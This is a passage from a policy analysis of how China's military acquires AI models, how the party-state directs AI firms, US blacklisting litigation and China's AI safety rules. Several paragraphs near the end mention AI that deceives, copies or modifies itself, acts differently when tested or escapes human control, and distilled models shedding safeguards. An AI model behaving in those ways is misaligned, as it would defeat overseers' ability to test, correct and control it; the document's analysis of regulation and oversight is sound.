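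American companies use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it ran customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and both Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. A notice that names DeepSeek therefore shows only that some officer wanted the model, and is poor evidence that the company works for the PLA.

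In the two years to December 2024, the companies that won the PLA's AI contracts were largely not the ones that trained China's best-known models. The winners' locations are consistent with this, as only five of the repeat winners in the CSET study have their headquarters in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The data end just before DeepSeek became famous, so later award notices could show a different pattern.

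In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article, McFaul and Bresnick similarly distinguish between buying from nontraditional vendors and adopting open models. They believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models. If so, slower commercial development would eventually slow the PLA as well. A promise to slow down would therefore be more valuable to other countries and harder for Beijing to keep.

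A freeze on training new models may set the PLA back less than they imply, at least at first. In May 2025, one PLA laboratory wanted to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion to study how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Models of that size are far from the frontier and can run on a few servers, and the PLA could keep using them during a freeze. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judges that the PLA is probably prioritising specialised models for intelligence work because general-purpose ones have limits there.

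The forms of restraint therefore affect the PLA differently. If a laboratory kept a new model's parameters private, the PLA could no longer download the model, but it could still ask the developer for access, and outsiders would be less likely to learn of this. A ban on overseas access, which Beijing has reportedly considered for its most advanced models, would not affect the PLA. If a developer forbade military use, only the Central Military Commission could enforce the rule on networks the developer can't see.

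### Chips for the army's own servers

The PLA depends partly on foreign hardware to run models on its networks. The laboratory that wanted to study radar and infrared signatures asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American export rules bar from sale to China. In July 2024, another unit sought time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, though they cannot tell how many succeeded.

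The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that the PLA was still trying to get around export controls because Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon lag behind, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that the PLA does not need American chips and "simply can't rely" on them for security reasons, and many of the requests do require domestic technology.

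The threat of a chip cut-off could therefore still help hold China to a promise, though some units are already looking for ways around such penalties.

### The House committees' findings

Two US House committees published more recent procurement records in a joint report on 20 November 2026. The House Select Committee on China announced it in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report came from that committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and the Homeland Security Committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino. Both are Republicans, and they use the findings to argue for tighter limits on Chinese models in the United States. Most of the investigation concerned American companies that use those models.

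IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an account by an Indian news agency, describes the military notices:

- In October 2024 the PLA wanted the GLM models of Zhipu, a leading Beijing AI company, to run on a military office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support work with both Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In May it invited comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models on an internal network without internet access. The models would help to write software and build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves.
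- On 2 July it asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to draft medical records and assist with clinical decisions.
- On 10 July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where personnel practise attacking and defending computers.

The cyber-range notice attracted the most attention because it included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". It describes a training facility, and the committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick had already described a March 2025 cyber-range notice from a military unit in Anhui province that used the same two phrases. The notices may belong to one project, or one unit may have copied another's wording, so they may not be evidence of two separate programmes.

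These records are consistent with what CSET and Jamestown researchers found independently, so the chairmen's politics are less of a reason to doubt the records. The medical notice is a reminder that an army as large as China's has hospitals, offices and paperwork, and that some of its demand for language models looks much like any other large employer's.

No such public evidence supports the committees' other finding. They reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand this bureau to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They inferred from these visits, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the bureau had some line of contact. In American intelligence reports, that phrase usually means the information is credible and plausible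 but not strong enough for a firmer judgement. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, and the report has a classified annex.

If the finding is correct, it matters more than any of the notices. The PLA can download Zhipu's open models, so repeated visits suggest that the unit wanted something else. It might have wanted technical help, early access to an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. It might also have come to warn the company about security, or to buy an ordinary product. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Zhipu's newest open model was by then unusually good at cyber operations. That gives a cyber unit an obvious reason for interest, but it doesn't show whether Zhipu agreed to help.

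Early access would be the most troubling of these possibilities for the credibility of restraint, because even if a promise to withhold dangerous models from the public were kept, the PLA would have them and others would not.

### Learning from American models

Chinese military researchers have also drawn on models from companies that did not consent, through distillation. This means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch. Distillation is common and often legitimate, and the dispute is over developers who use another company's model without permission.

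*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), published on 31 July, reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Much of the material came from Sunny Cheung (2026), a Jamestown Foundation fellow who analysed more than 60 of the papers in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Reuters checked those papers and found about two dozen further cases. (Sunny Cheung is not the Cheung who wrote on China's integrated strategic system.)

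The clearest case is that of Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wanted an AI model that could work with sensitive military source code, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carried the Reuters text, reports that they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a model that classifies social media posts.

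Other papers in the review have less to do with American models than the headline suggests. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video after losing contact with its operators. The Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for target recognition in simulated operations at sea. Reuters does not report that either group copied an American system, and shrinking one's own model to fit on a drone is routine engineering.

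The American models in the two clear cases were also old or small by 2026 standards, and a distilled model acquires only some of the original model's abilities. Sunny Cheung is more concerned about papers that record a Western model's reasoning steps, because good reasoning is expensive to develop and a model can't learn it from answers alone. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, added that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. China's government rejects the wider American accusations of improper distillation and accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism".

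Distillation complicates an agreement to slow AI development. If both countries stopped training larger models, Chinese military researchers could still improve their small ones by training them on the outputs of the best models already available, including American ones. This would need only modest computing power, so it would be much harder to detect than a frontier training run.

### Does fusion deserve the credit?

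Much in these records supports sceptics of military-civil fusion. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, made the sceptical case in 2021, before the PLA had issued any of the notices discussed here. The stated awards since then total $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of China's military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year, though the missing prices would raise the sum. State-owned groups still win the most valuable work, and McFaul and colleagues find that these groups remain protected from competition for major weapons.

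Corruption also persists. The PLA barred 100 Trust, which integrates DeepSeek tools, from military procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding documents. Such violations are common in Chinese military procurement, but 100 Trust was one of the private firms that military-civil fusion was supposed to bring in. If the PLA cannot trust a bidder's documents, it will find it difficult to judge the bidder's software and has some reason to return to suppliers it knows.

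The sceptics' argument about money has a weakness, however, because price is a poor guide to the importance of software that the buyer can download for free. A unit that installs Qwen on its existing servers may gain a great deal without adding anything to the spending total. Small sums are also normal for prototypes, and successful prototypes may lead to larger, unpublished contracts.

Military-civil fusion has had some successes. Sichuan Tengden sold the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete military system. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, including 73 founded from 2015 to 2017, when Xi made fusion a national strategy.

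The timing suggests that fusion policy led to the firms' founding, but those were also boom years for Chinese technology companies of every kind. McFaul and colleagues say that their data offer little insight into why the firms were founded. Showing that fusion policy was the cause would require a comparison, such as one between provinces that adopted fusion reforms early and similar provinces that adopted them late, and nobody has published one with these data.

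Fusion policy probably matters least for openly published models, which are the frontier AI that the PLA can obtain most easily. Laboratories publish them to attract users and developers, with encouragement and money from the state, and the PLA benefits along with everyone else. No official has to order DeepSeek to hand anything over. This is very different from the forced sharing that Mike Pence described, and in one respect it is worse for foreigners, because a company could stall if it were forced to cooperate but has no further say once it has published its model.

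The award notices contain no clear case of compulsion either. Thousands of organisations bid for PLA work, apparently because they wanted the money and the status. The notices can't show what would happen to a firm that refused, because a refusal would not produce one. But the number of willing bidders suggests that if China's leaders wanted to restrain military AI, they would have to restrain sellers as well as their own officers, and would have to start with models that the army can already run without outside help.

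## What the party-state gains from AI firms and how it directs them

Other official bodies besides the PLA would lose something if China held its AI companies back. Economic planners want the companies to produce growth, the police and the censors want tools, and ministries worried about American export controls want a home market for Chinese chips. Each of these interests gives the leadership more to gain from breaking a promise of restraint. The party-state also has many ways to direct the companies, most of which don't require a formal order.

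### Growth, control, chips and influence

The State Council and the NDRC, which are responsible for economic growth, have the broadest interest. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Yu notes that provinces and cities also compete for AI talent and investment. Much of this growth would come from using existing models in factories, hospitals and offices, so a pause in frontier training would reduce it less than one might expect from the targets. Officials whose careers depend on the targets might resist a pause anyway.

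The Ministry of Public Security gains tools for surveillance and investigation. Jamestown's October 2025 study of DeepSeek covered police systems as well as military ones. Internet companies help the CAC with censorship because they must remove banned content at their own expense. The CAC reported that more than 960,000 items were removed in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. Both bodies have reason to want AI that recognises faces or forbidden text, and to distrust a powerful chatbot in the hands of the public. They might therefore support limits on what companies release but oppose limits on what the state may use.

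MIIT and the NDRC want China to depend less on foreign technology. Yu describes how procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance steer state-linked data centres away from Nvidia and towards Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers. This guarantees some demand for domestic chips while they improve, though imported chips still dominate the most advanced uses. AI companies are useful customers because chip designers learn from those that train large models on their chips. If China succeeds, the threat of cutting off its chip supply would also do less to deter it from breaking a promise.

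Open-weight models give China influence abroad. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committee concludes that Beijing is deliberately making other countries dependent. The State Council's call is good evidence that the government wants influence, but the academy's phrase is weaker evidence, because researchers in China, as elsewhere, often present a commercial trend as a national strategy. Users who have downloaded a model can keep running it without the developer, whereas a Huawei network needs parts and updates. Dependence would come later, if new versions were better and carried stricter licences. The committee reports that some Chinese licences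 already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

Withholding a dangerous model would cost Beijing some of this influence, whereas a limit on military use would cost it none.

### Funds, small shareholdings and Party branches

State investment funds give officials a direct stake in AI companies. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI industry fund with about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). Two months later, city-backed funds in Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan into Zhipu. The House committee writes that leading Chinese developers are absorbing heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

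State funding gives officials more control over some frontier developers than others. A company that loses money and needs another round of investment will listen to its investors. Alibaba has less need to, because it can pay for AI research out of its shopping and cloud businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and relied on that fund's money in its first years. A fund manager's usual threat, to withhold further money, also works slowly on a company that has already raised enough for its next model.

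Special-management shares, often called "golden shares", give the state more control than the size of its stake would normally carry. In 2021 a company owned by three state entities bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. One of those owners was an internet investment fund that the CAC had helped to found. In January 2023 the *Financial Times* reported a similar 1 percent purchase in an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. Both subsidiaries handled media and content. The purchases show that the CAC wanted a seat where companies decide what people read and watch, but they are poor evidence that a state director can stop a training run elsewhere in the group.

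Private companies have Party organisations, as state-owned ones do. The Party Charter requires one wherever a workplace has at least three full Party members, and the Company Law obliges companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses and decides major questions, but in a private company the Charter gives it the task of carrying out Party policy, guiding and overseeing the company's compliance with the law, and promoting the company's healthy development. A private company's Party secretary therefore has no written power to overrule the board, though a founder might hesitate to ignore the secretary. Committee members could also notice a forbidden project, which would help Beijing police its own promise, but they report to the Party and not to foreign inspectors.

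### Computing, travel and sales

Governments in China also subsidise computing power for AI developers. Under the national project "East Data, West Computing", which began in 2022, they have built clusters of data centres in Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap. Some cities give companies vouchers that cover part of their computing bills. Shenzhen, for instance, planned to issue up to 500 million yuan of "training vouchers" a year.

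Subsidised computing is probably the most useful financial lever for restraint. A government that pays for a training run can ask how large it is and refuse to pay for the next one. A cap on training would be easiest to enforce on a start-up that rents subsidised machines and hardest on Alibaba or Huawei, which run their own data centres.

The state can also restrict where AI researchers go and what their employers sell. The Exit and Entry Administration Law lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving if a State Council department decides that the departure might endanger national security or interests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those advised had good reason to comply, since the authorities could bar them from leaving. The Ministry of Commerce keeps a catalogue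 of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020 the government added personalised recommendation algorithms to it, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

These restrictions keep people and technology in China. They are strong evidence that officials can make AI companies give up something valuable, in this case contact with foreigners, but they don't slow AI work inside the country. Travel limits could even make a secret breach harder to detect, because researchers who can't leave have fewer chances to tell outsiders about it.

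### What the security laws require

Foreign governments most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies may ask organisations and citizens for "necessary" support. Anyone who obstructs the agencies risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. A company may complain about officers who exceed their powers, but it cannot ask an independent judge to review a request before it complies.

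Murray Scot Tanner, an analyst of Chinese security policy, argued in *Lawfare* in 2017 that the law might require Chinese companies to help gather intelligence, adding to their existing duty to guard against foreign spies. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun wrote in a 2018 opinion for Huawei that Chinese law does not empower the authorities to make a manufacturer build hidden access into its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that such an opinion misses the main problem, which is that legal texts do little to constrain the party-state.

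The wording of Article 7 gives the narrow reading some support. The article concerns intelligence work and does not oblige a company to sell the army a targeting system. Pompeo's claim about forced sharing with the military goes well beyond it. But Clarke's objection matters more to a foreign government, which cares about what a company would do if an officer from the Ministry of State Security asked for an unreleased model. A company that thought the request unlawful would have to raise this with the same party-state that made it.

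The mobilisation laws give the state wider powers but apply less often. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the state may requisition civilian resources once it has decided to mobilise, and every organisation and individual must accept a lawful requisition. The law defines these resources as facilities, equipment, sites and other materials that serve production, services and daily life. This definition clearly covers data centres. It is less clear that a model's trained parameters count as "materials", but an army that had taken over the data centre could probably take them anyway.

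The grounds for mobilisation are also open to dispute. The legislature's standing committee makes the decision, which may be a safeguard in peacetime, but China's 2020 revision of its National Defence Law added threats to "development interests" to the grounds for mobilising, alongside threats to sovereignty and security. The new wording could be read to cover a severe technology embargo, though a more cautious reading is that mobilisation would happen only in or near a war.

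Neither law would help much to enforce restraint, because both set out what companies must give the state and don't limit what they can build. Article 7's duty of secrecy would also hinder foreign monitoring, since an engineer who revealed that an intelligence agency had asked for a forbidden model could be breaking the law.

### One ministry with several jobs

MIIT is the clearest case of the double role. It set up a committee for AI standards in December 2024. It also has a defence-industry agency, SASTIND, whose head has usually been an MIIT vice-minister as well. Two of the "Seven Sons" universities under its supervision, Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, train engineers for both commercial technology companies and the defence industry.

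If China agreed to a limit on AI training and asked the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) to help enforce it, the ministry could use what it knows from dealing with data centres, telecoms networks and chip makers every day. But it would also be limiting an industry whose growth it has to deliver, and slowing research at universities that work for the army. Any technical standard it wrote could be loose enough to let the industry keep growing and the research continue.

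This conflict probably comes more from the ministry's civilian work than from its military role. Most of MIIT's work concerns cars, telecoms, software, small manufacturers and other civilian industry, so an official who wanted to go easy on Alibaba would more likely be thinking of growth than of the PLA. Industry ministries elsewhere have the same bias, and outsiders can't tell from a weak rule whether it was meant to help growth or the PLA.

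### Alibaba, Baidu and the Pentagon's list

The US government treats a tie to MIIT as evidence of military-civil fusion. Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The latest list, announced on 8 June 2026, covers 188 entities, according to the Associated Press's *Alibaba sues the U.S. Defense Department* (2026). The Pentagon can't award contracts to listed companies, and from 2027 it can't buy their products through third parties.

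Congress now requires the Pentagon to give a reason for each entry on its list of Chinese military companies. The reasons in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* are a sentence or two long. According to the notice, Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, the owner of central state enterprises, and contributes to military-civil fusion "because it is affiliated with MIIT". The entries for Baidu and the facial-recognition company SenseTime use the same words. The notice contains no evidence for these affiliations or description of what the companies did for the PLA.

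The Pentagon's grounds vary a great deal in how much they reveal about military work:

| Stated ground | Example | Value as evidence of military work |
|---|---|---|
| A military production licence | Geosun | Strong, since a company seeks one in order to make military goods |
| Direct affiliation with the PLA | The drone maker CH UAV | Potentially strong, but the notice does not describe the tie |
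| Indirect affiliation with the PLA | Tencent | Unclear without the underlying facts |
| SASAC ownership | China Electronics Technology Group; China Three Gorges | Weak alone, since SASAC owns dam operators as well as radar makers |
| A "Little Giant" or "Single Champion" award | The robot maker Unitree; the solar company JA Solar | Weak, since these are awards for promising or leading manufacturers |
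| Affiliation with MIIT | Alibaba; Baidu; the carmaker NIO | Weak, since the ministry oversees most of civilian industry |

The label may still be correct in law. The statute counts affiliation with MIIT as one way of being a fusion contributor, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, told a court that "affiliated" means something like effective control. The US government replied that Congress had defined the term in a later bill as "in close formal or informal association", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Defends DOD's Definition of Affiliation in Designating Chinese Military Companies* (2025). On that definition, a joint research project with the ministry might be enough.

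Alibaba answered in the lawsuit it filed in June that "a regulator is not an affiliate". It argued that every firm operating in China, including American ones, has to comply with MIIT's rules, according to the American broadcaster KIRO 7. Alibaba also said that it has an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with SASAC. In a statement to the state-run Global Times, it denied being part of any fusion strategy (*Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms*, 2026). Baidu told the same outlet that there was "no credible justification" for its listing.

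A calculation with invented numbers shows why Alibaba's argument matters. Suppose that 10 percent of large Chinese technology companies do military AI work, and that all of these have ties to MIIT, as do 90 percent of the others. Learning that a company has such ties raises the chance that it does military work from 10 percent to only 11 percent. Suppose instead that half of the military suppliers hold a military production licence, and only 1 percent of other companies do. Learning that a company has a licence raises the chance from 10 percent to about 85 percent.

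A federal appeals court ruling from August 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), gives some idea of the evidence behind the list. The NDRC had named the drone maker DJI a "National Enterprise Technology Center". The court held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer from this title that DJI received state assistance, because the title brings tax breaks and subsidies and the NDRC takes part in military planning. But a news article in the record put the number of such centres at 1,636, and DJI argued that they included Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell. The court did not accept that the Pentagon therefore had to list them too.

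The same appeals court sent the other half of the case against DJI back to the lower court. The Pentagon had redacted everything except the heading in its explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The lower court had filled the gap with arguments from the government's lawyers, which the law does not allow. The classified pages may contain good evidence, but nobody outside the government can assess it.

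WuXi AppTec, a drug-research company, exposed plainer mistakes by the Pentagon. Chen Xing (2026), in *WuXi AppTec's Challenge to Its 1260H Listing Wins an "Interim Victory"*, reports that the Pentagon said a fund linked to a state aircraft maker held 5.32 percent of WuXi. That figure was the share of the fund's own assets invested in WuXi, and the company put the fund's real stake at about 0.001 percent. The Pentagon had also claimed that a WuXi subsidiary won approval for joint research with a PLA hospital, but the original form named the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk as the applicant and the subsidiary as one of three outside laboratories.

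*WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a judge blocked WuXi's listing on 7 August and that the Pentagon removed the company in November, while keeping the right to list it again on further evidence. WuXi does not make AI, and its case did not depend on MIIT. But phrases such as "indirectly owned by SASAC" appear throughout the list, including in Unitree's entry, and in WuXi's case the phrase was based on a misread number.

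Four days after the DJI decision, Garcia (2026) ruled in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. The court did not decide what "affiliated" means, so the argument about MIIT remains open. Alibaba is still on the list, but on 26 October it won a narrower order that stops the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they do business with Alibaba's lobbyists (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*).

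Diplomacy also seems to have affected the list. The Pentagon posted a version in February 2026 and took it down within minutes, which gave companies months to lobby, according to Fortune (2026). The June version was much the same but restored two memory-chip makers that the February version had dropped.

Alibaba may still do military work. According to Asia Times, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gives the PLA customer data, AI services and details of unpatched software flaws for operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the allegation. If the memo is accurate, it is far better evidence of military work than any tie to a ministry, but the intelligence behind it is not public. The list also omits DeepSeek and Zhipu, whose models PLA units have requested by name. Their omission doesn't rule out military work either, because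 the list covers only companies that operate in the United States and part of it may be classified. The procurement notices would give a foreign government a better idea than the list of which companies' restraint would affect the PLA.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American military also depends on private AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's Claude became the Pentagon's most widely deployed frontier model. Asia Times reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in choosing targets in Iran.

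Anthropic then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In March 2026 it declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems, and Anthropic sued.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert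 Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

This contrast favours the United States less than it may first appear. The US government punished a company for insisting on limits. In this case, the company's right to refuse did not restrain the military, which reportedly went on using Claude in Iran after the ban. The president can also make companies give priority to defence orders under the Defense Production Act.

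Foreign governments learned from the refusal which uses the Pentagon wanted to keep open, what the company objected to and how judges saw the matter. No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have refused the PLA's terms and sued over the consequences. Some may have refused quietly or stalled, and others may never have had a reason to refuse. Alibaba has asked a court to overrule a defence ministry, but the case was against the Pentagon, in San Jose.

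An American company can adopt restraints that its government doesn't want, at least for a while, though it will face consequences. In China, a company that wanted to keep a model from the army would need the leadership's support. Companies' weakness relative to the leadership would also make it harder for them to fight any limits it set on AI.

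## Who writes China's AI safety rules and what they require

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must convince the CAC that the model will rarely produce forbidden content. This is the strictest part of China's AI regulation. The rules are much weaker on the dangers of very capable models, such as helping someone attack a power grid or acting against their developer's instructions. If the party-state's own interest in AI has softened its rules, the evidence is most likely to be in how it regulates these dangers.

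### From laboratory to public launch

The main obligations come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies issued in July 2023. Anyone whose service can sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. In practice, this covers almost every public chatbot.

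Most of the technical detail is in a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April 2025. A start-up training a new model on web pages must first sample each source, and it can't use one in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the pages, it must sample them again and then filter what is left. If it uses foreign data, it must combine it with Chinese data.

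The company then tests the finished model or hires an outside assessor to do so. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 types of risk the standard lists. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out forbidden content, and answer all others.

The standard grew out of a technical document that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024. The document required a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to try at least 1,000 of them on the model. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a second set it should answer. The second set included questions about China's political system and history, so a company could not pass with a chatbot that refused all political questions.

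Next, the company sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its user agreement. Officials test the model with their own questions before the national CAC decides. The process usually takes months. This "filing" works much more like a licence than a notification, because a company that launches without it is breaking the rules. An app that only calls a model that another company has already filed goes through a lighter registration with the provincial office.

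The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 at the end of 2025. It can therefore process many models, and the procedure hasn't stopped Chinese companies from launching them. These totals aren't enough to judge how strict the procedure is, because the CAC does not publish how many applications it rejects or how many companies withdraw.

Since September 2025, companies that run AI services have had to put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that might mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms have to check for the hidden label when users upload a file.

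If a chatbot produces illegal content, the 2023 measures require the company to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Inspectors can also make the company explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. For violations that no other law covers, officials can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend the service. Heavier penalties come from other laws, such as the amended Cybersecurity Law, which allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in the most serious cases, including some failures to remove banned content.

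### Forbidden speech and dangerous capabilities

The 31 types of risk are mainly about what a model says. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system or break up the country, though this group also includes terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct, and seven concern violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two cover inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields like medicine.

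None of them measures dangerous capability. A chatbot that explained how to build a bomb would probably still fail, because the answer would count as terrorist or otherwise illegal content. But the test examines single answers to single questions, so it does not measure whether an AI agent can break into a company's network over several hours, or whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

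The 90 percent pass mark would also work badly for dangerous capabilities. If a company spread 1,000 test questions evenly over the 31 types, each type would get about 32, and a model could fail every question in three types and still pass with just over 90 percent. This is perhaps tolerable for insults or false advertising, since filters on the finished service will catch some of the model's errors. It would make little sense for instructions on making a pathogen, where a single good answer could be enough.

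In its February 2024 document, TC260 told developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to misuse for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. The introduction to the 2025 national standard contains no such warning. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, noted in *AI Safety in China #21* that China's first national standards on AI security still focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. TC260 may have left out the warning because a standard is supposed to contain testable requirements, and in 2025 there was no agreed test for self-replication. Even so, a company preparing to file has little reason to look for abilities such as deception or self-replication.

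State institutes do test models for other dangers, but outside the filing process. CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, invites companies to join its safety tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 the institute rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. One was rated "controllable risk", three low-risk and nine medium-risk, and the other two presumably did worse. Most of CAICT's published results are anonymous, so they can't help customers avoid a risky model or foreign governments check whether a particular company has improved.

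### Which of the rules are binding

China has many AI documents with official-sounding titles, and they differ greatly in what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | What it adds on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force 1 January 2026 | National law | Support for AI development, a general call for risk monitoring, higher fines |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force 15 August 2023 | Binding rules from the CAC and six other bodies | Assessment, filing, correction of illegal output |
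| Labelling measures and their technical standard | In force 1 September 2025 | Binding rules and a mandatory standard | Visible and hidden labels |
| *Basic Safety Requirements* | In force 1 November 2025 | Recommended standard that officials use in filing | Data checks, the 31 risks, the 90 percent pass mark |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Policy guidance | Human control over agents' decisions |
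| TC260's three safety frameworks | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Not mandatory | Lists of risks and countermeasures, including loss of control |
| Companies' safety commitments | From December 2024 | Voluntary | Safety teams, testing before release, research on frontier risks |

The Cybersecurity Law has the greatest legal force but requires the least of AI developers in particular. Its new article on AI combines promotion and supervision. It commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical norms and risk monitoring, but it sets no test that a model has to pass.

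The *Basic Safety Requirements* are only a recommended standard, but they matter more to companies than the law does. Their introduction states that they support filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignored them would have trouble launching its product. CSET's translators added a note to the English version saying it was unclear how far officials could enforce the stricter measures, given the "cutthroat competition" and rapid release of new models in China.

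The CAC and other agencies jointly issued the agent guidelines in May 2026. The guidelines sort decisions into those only a human may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone, according to *China's First Policy Framework for AI* (2026), a post on the security blog AppSec Adventures. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, adds that developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk. These provisions are much closer to frontier safety concerns than anything in the filing tests. But the document's full title refers to the "innovative development" of agents as well as their standardised use, and policy guidance of this kind usually needs later rules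 or standards to give it force.

TC260 listed agent safety among its six priorities for 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report on agent security that proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report included limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, but it is mostly about ordinary operating problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

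Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance that CAICT helps to run. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release and study frontier risks. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes him and warns that the Party's goals for AI severely constrain what individual companies and scientists can do.

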